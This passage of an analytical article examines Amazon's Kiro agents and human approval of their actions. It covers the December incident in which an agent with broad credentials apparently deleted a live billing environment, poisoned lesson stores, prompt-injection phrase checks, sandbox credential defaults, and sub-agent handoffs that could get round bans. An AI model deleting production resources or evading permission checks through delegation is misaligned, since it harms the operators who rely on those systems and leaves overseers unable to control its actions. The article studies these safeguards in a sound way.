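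An agent's reading can also be valuable in itself. In an earlier incident, an alarm suggested that a new model was short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to a record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers, while the others had none. The team investigated why and found a hidden bug in a system that theirs depends on. An engineer could have done the same work, but probably not at night, during an incident, across dozens of accounts.

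The agent has a library of 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation, and opens one only when a ticket matches it. The team had found that putting every playbook into the prompt stopped working at about the tenth. For ambiguous judgements, the system queries models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Agreement is less informative, because three models given the same misleading log may all give the same wrong answer.

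### Mistakes that spread through the agent's notes

When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction and adds it to every later session. Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs, which could mean one run in ten or one in fifty. The count includes only the errors that someone noticed. An engineer woken at night to read a tidy, confidently worded diagnosis is in much the same position as the radiologists who followed bad suggestions. The agent links each claim to the query behind it, which makes checking quicker only if the engineer opens the links.

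The team admits that this system of corrections has failed. The software that captured lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. Because a stored lesson goes into all future sessions, one piece of bad text could mislead many investigations. The agent could have caused harm this way even without the ability to change production, because a false diagnosis can lead an engineer with full access to make the wrong repair.

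The same thing happened in Amazon's retail business, when an engineer acted on an AI tool's reading of an old wiki page. The Kiro team's agent helps prevent a repeat because it also corrects the documentation that misled it. But a wrong correction puts an error into a page that people and other agents will trust. For new playbooks, the team has the agent write a draft and an engineer review it.

### The December task under this design

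If the engineer in December had given the Cost Explorer problem to an agent like this one, it would have read the logs and posted a diagnosis, perhaps with a recommendation to rebuild the environment. It could not have deleted anything, because its AWS credentials don't allow changes. Its evidence would also have come from a particular account, so an engineer who had mistaken production for a test copy could have noticed the error.

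Somebody would still have had to make the repair. If the engineer had accepted the recommendation and passed it to an ordinary Kiro session with the same broad role, the same outage could have happened. A careful investigation might even have made the engineer less likely to question the plan.

AWS has described a system in which its DevOps Agent finds the cause of a fault and writes a plan for fixing it. Automated services then pass the plan to Kiro, which can read files, write files and run commands without asking for authorisation. Kiro prepares the fix, and a person reviews it as a pull request.

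This arrangement has one human decision, made before the change reaches the live system. A plan to replace the Cost Explorer environment would have appeared as an edit to a template, which a colleague could have questioned. But Kiro can run any command that the build system's role permits. If that role had access to production, Kiro could delete the environment before there was a pull request to review. The design is safe only if whoever sets it up restricts that role's permissions correctly.

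It is also slower than letting an agent act directly. An hour's delay would have mattered little for a billing tool that few customers missed. The same delay may matter more to a team whose checkout page has failed, and engineers ask for broad access under that kind of pressure.

### Checks that run without a person

If people approve fewer steps, software has to catch more of the dangerous ones. A design on the AWS architecture blog checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs and scores it on six signals. It looks for phrases known from prompt injection, and a single match blocks the call and lowers the agent's trust score. It also looks for passwords and keys in the call, and for tools that match a list of destructive operations.

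Such pattern matching is fast and isn't subject to fatigue, but it catches only the patterns someone has listed. An update to a CloudFormation template can replace a database without containing the word "delete". If Kiro did start a replacement that way, as Quinn believes, a simple list of dangerous words might have missed it. A check that first worked out which resources the update would remove would have been much more likely to catch it.

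Kiro Crew, one of the products through which customers could use Kiro's agents by August, restricts what an agent's programs can find on the computer. By default, it hides credentials for Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but not AWS credentials or the keys engineers use to log in to other machines, so that common tools keep working. A strict mode hides all of these. If Kiro Crew can't set up the restrictions on a computer, it is designed not to start.

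The default fits poorly with Brandwine's advice. An agent that finds an engineer's AWS credentials can act with the engineer's role, and the AWS log may then show the engineer's name. Crew also records every decision in its own security log, but Kiro says this log isn't a gate, so it wouldn't stop an agent from acting. Customers who want a separate identity for each agent have to set it up themselves. Amazon's internal set-up may well be stricter than the product's default.

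An agent can also start sub-agents to do parts of its work, which creates a risk that it will get around a ban by handing off the task. Kiro prevents this by checking each sub-agent's call against both the sub-agent's own permissions and those of the session that started it, then applying the stricter result.

Other automatic checks, such as the tests that Kiro derives from a specification, assess whether code is correct. In one example, they check that no two car park tickets ever have the same number. According to Kiro, these tests provide evidence but not proof. If a fault appears in one in 10,000 sequences of operations, a run of 1,000 random sequences has only about a 10% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095).

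None of this would show whether an agent should delete the car park's live database. Permission checks matter more for an agent's actions, and someone still has to decide what those checks should forbid.

### Approvals that Amazon still recommends

Amazon still recommends human approval for some actions. Under its guidance for customers, agents take low-risk, reversible actions automatically and medium-risk ones while keeping the operator informed, but high-risk or irreversible actions need a person's explicit approval. AWS rates the risk of having no such arrangement as high. It also warns against approval systems with no time limit or fallback, because an agent could wait indefinitely for a reviewer who is away. However, a fallback that lets the action proceed would treat the reviewer's absence as approval.

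A post about agents built on Bedrock similarly calls a human in the loop "essential" for sensitive operations, and AWS cites database changes as an example of work where mistakes have serious consequences. At AWS's re:Invent conference in 2025, the talk *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems* recommended deliberate checkpoints because nobody can reason about every path that several cooperating agents might take. The speaker, Mahapatro, also said that responsibility doesn't pass to the agent when something fails in production. People at Amazon were therefore already making half of Brandwine's argument around the time of the outage, alongside advice to keep humans involved.

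These documents make the gap between Tarcza and Brandwine look smaller. Both could accept that a person should approve the deletion of a live environment. They would disagree about the hundreds of minor changes that come before it. Brandwine has the better case on those, provided that the company can tell which changes are minor. It would probably misclassify a rebuild as minor if the engineer wrongly believed it was happening in a test environment.

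### Amazon's interest in fewer approvals

Amazon makes money from agents, and an agent that stops for permission at every step is worth less to a customer. In December 2025, Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that "the next 80% to 90% of enterprise AI value will come from agents". AWS was then promoting Kiro and two other products as able to complete complex projects independently. Platformer notes that Amazon also sells a recruitment tool that conducts voice interviews with no human in the loop.

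Amazon's commercial interest is a good reason to want figures behind claims such as "dramatically better results", but not much of a reason to reject Brandwine's view of human approvers, which independent research largely supports. Amazon had the same interest in April, when Tarcza was insisting on approval for everything.

A more serious difficulty is that holding someone responsible after an outage doesn't prevent that outage. AWS itself gives this reason for checking calls in advance, writing that evaluation after execution "cannot undo damage". Accountability can help prevent an outage only if people expect to be held responsible. An engineer who knows that the log will connect an agent's actions to them may take the time to narrow the agent's role. Brandwine observed that people fear losing their jobs and agents don't, so the prospect of blame could make only the person more careful.

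But the person who deploys an agent often can't control how much access it gets. Under a rule that holds the deployer responsible, the engineer in December would take the blame for a badly set role that may have been another team's mistake. That is very close to blaming "user error", and Quinn objected in his newsletter, Last Week in AWS, that engineers deserve leaders who back them when things go wrong. Engineers who expect to be blamed may also be slower to report near misses, and a company needs those reports to find badly set roles before an agent causes damage through them.

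Companies don't agree on who should answer for such failures. Wondrasek cites a survey by the software company CloudBees in which 46% of 213 technology leaders said the chief technology officer or head of engineering was ultimately accountable when AI-generated code caused a production failure. An executive at that level can change how a company assigns roles, which the engineer on call usually can't.

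### Google, IBM and Microsoft

Technology companies' positions have less in common than CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond 'Human in the Loop'* (2026) implies. It suggests that the rest of the industry is coming to the same conclusion as Brandwine.

Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said in April that cybersecurity defence had moved from being led by people, to having a human in the loop, to being led by AI and overseen by people. An attacker's software may do its damage before anyone can answer a prompt, but replacing a billing environment doesn't require acting faster than an attacker.

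IBM comes closest to Brandwine in rejecting the human in the loop as a safeguard. It calls the practice "liability laundering", presumably because a company can blame the approver for a decision the approver had little chance of judging. IBM wants people to be accountable at every stage of an AI system's development. In the December outage, that would make whoever set the role and the team that built Kiro responsible as well as the engineer.

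Microsoft has kept a larger role for human approval. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in June for "loop learning", in which companies build their accumulated judgement into AI systems that improve with use, without a person checking every step. Yet Microsoft's agent for running cloud systems asks for human review by default. Its documentation recommends keeping that setting for production incidents and security alerts, and letting the agent act alone on test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. A team that followed this advice and knew the environment was live would have had a person review the Cost Explorer repair.

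In October, Nadella added that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. This is less work than approving each step, because people need to act only when something looks wrong. It would help most when somebody is watching a task that runs for hours. In December, engineers had reportedly left the agent to work "without intervention", and the deletion may have taken a single command, so the environment could have been gone before anyone thought to stop it.
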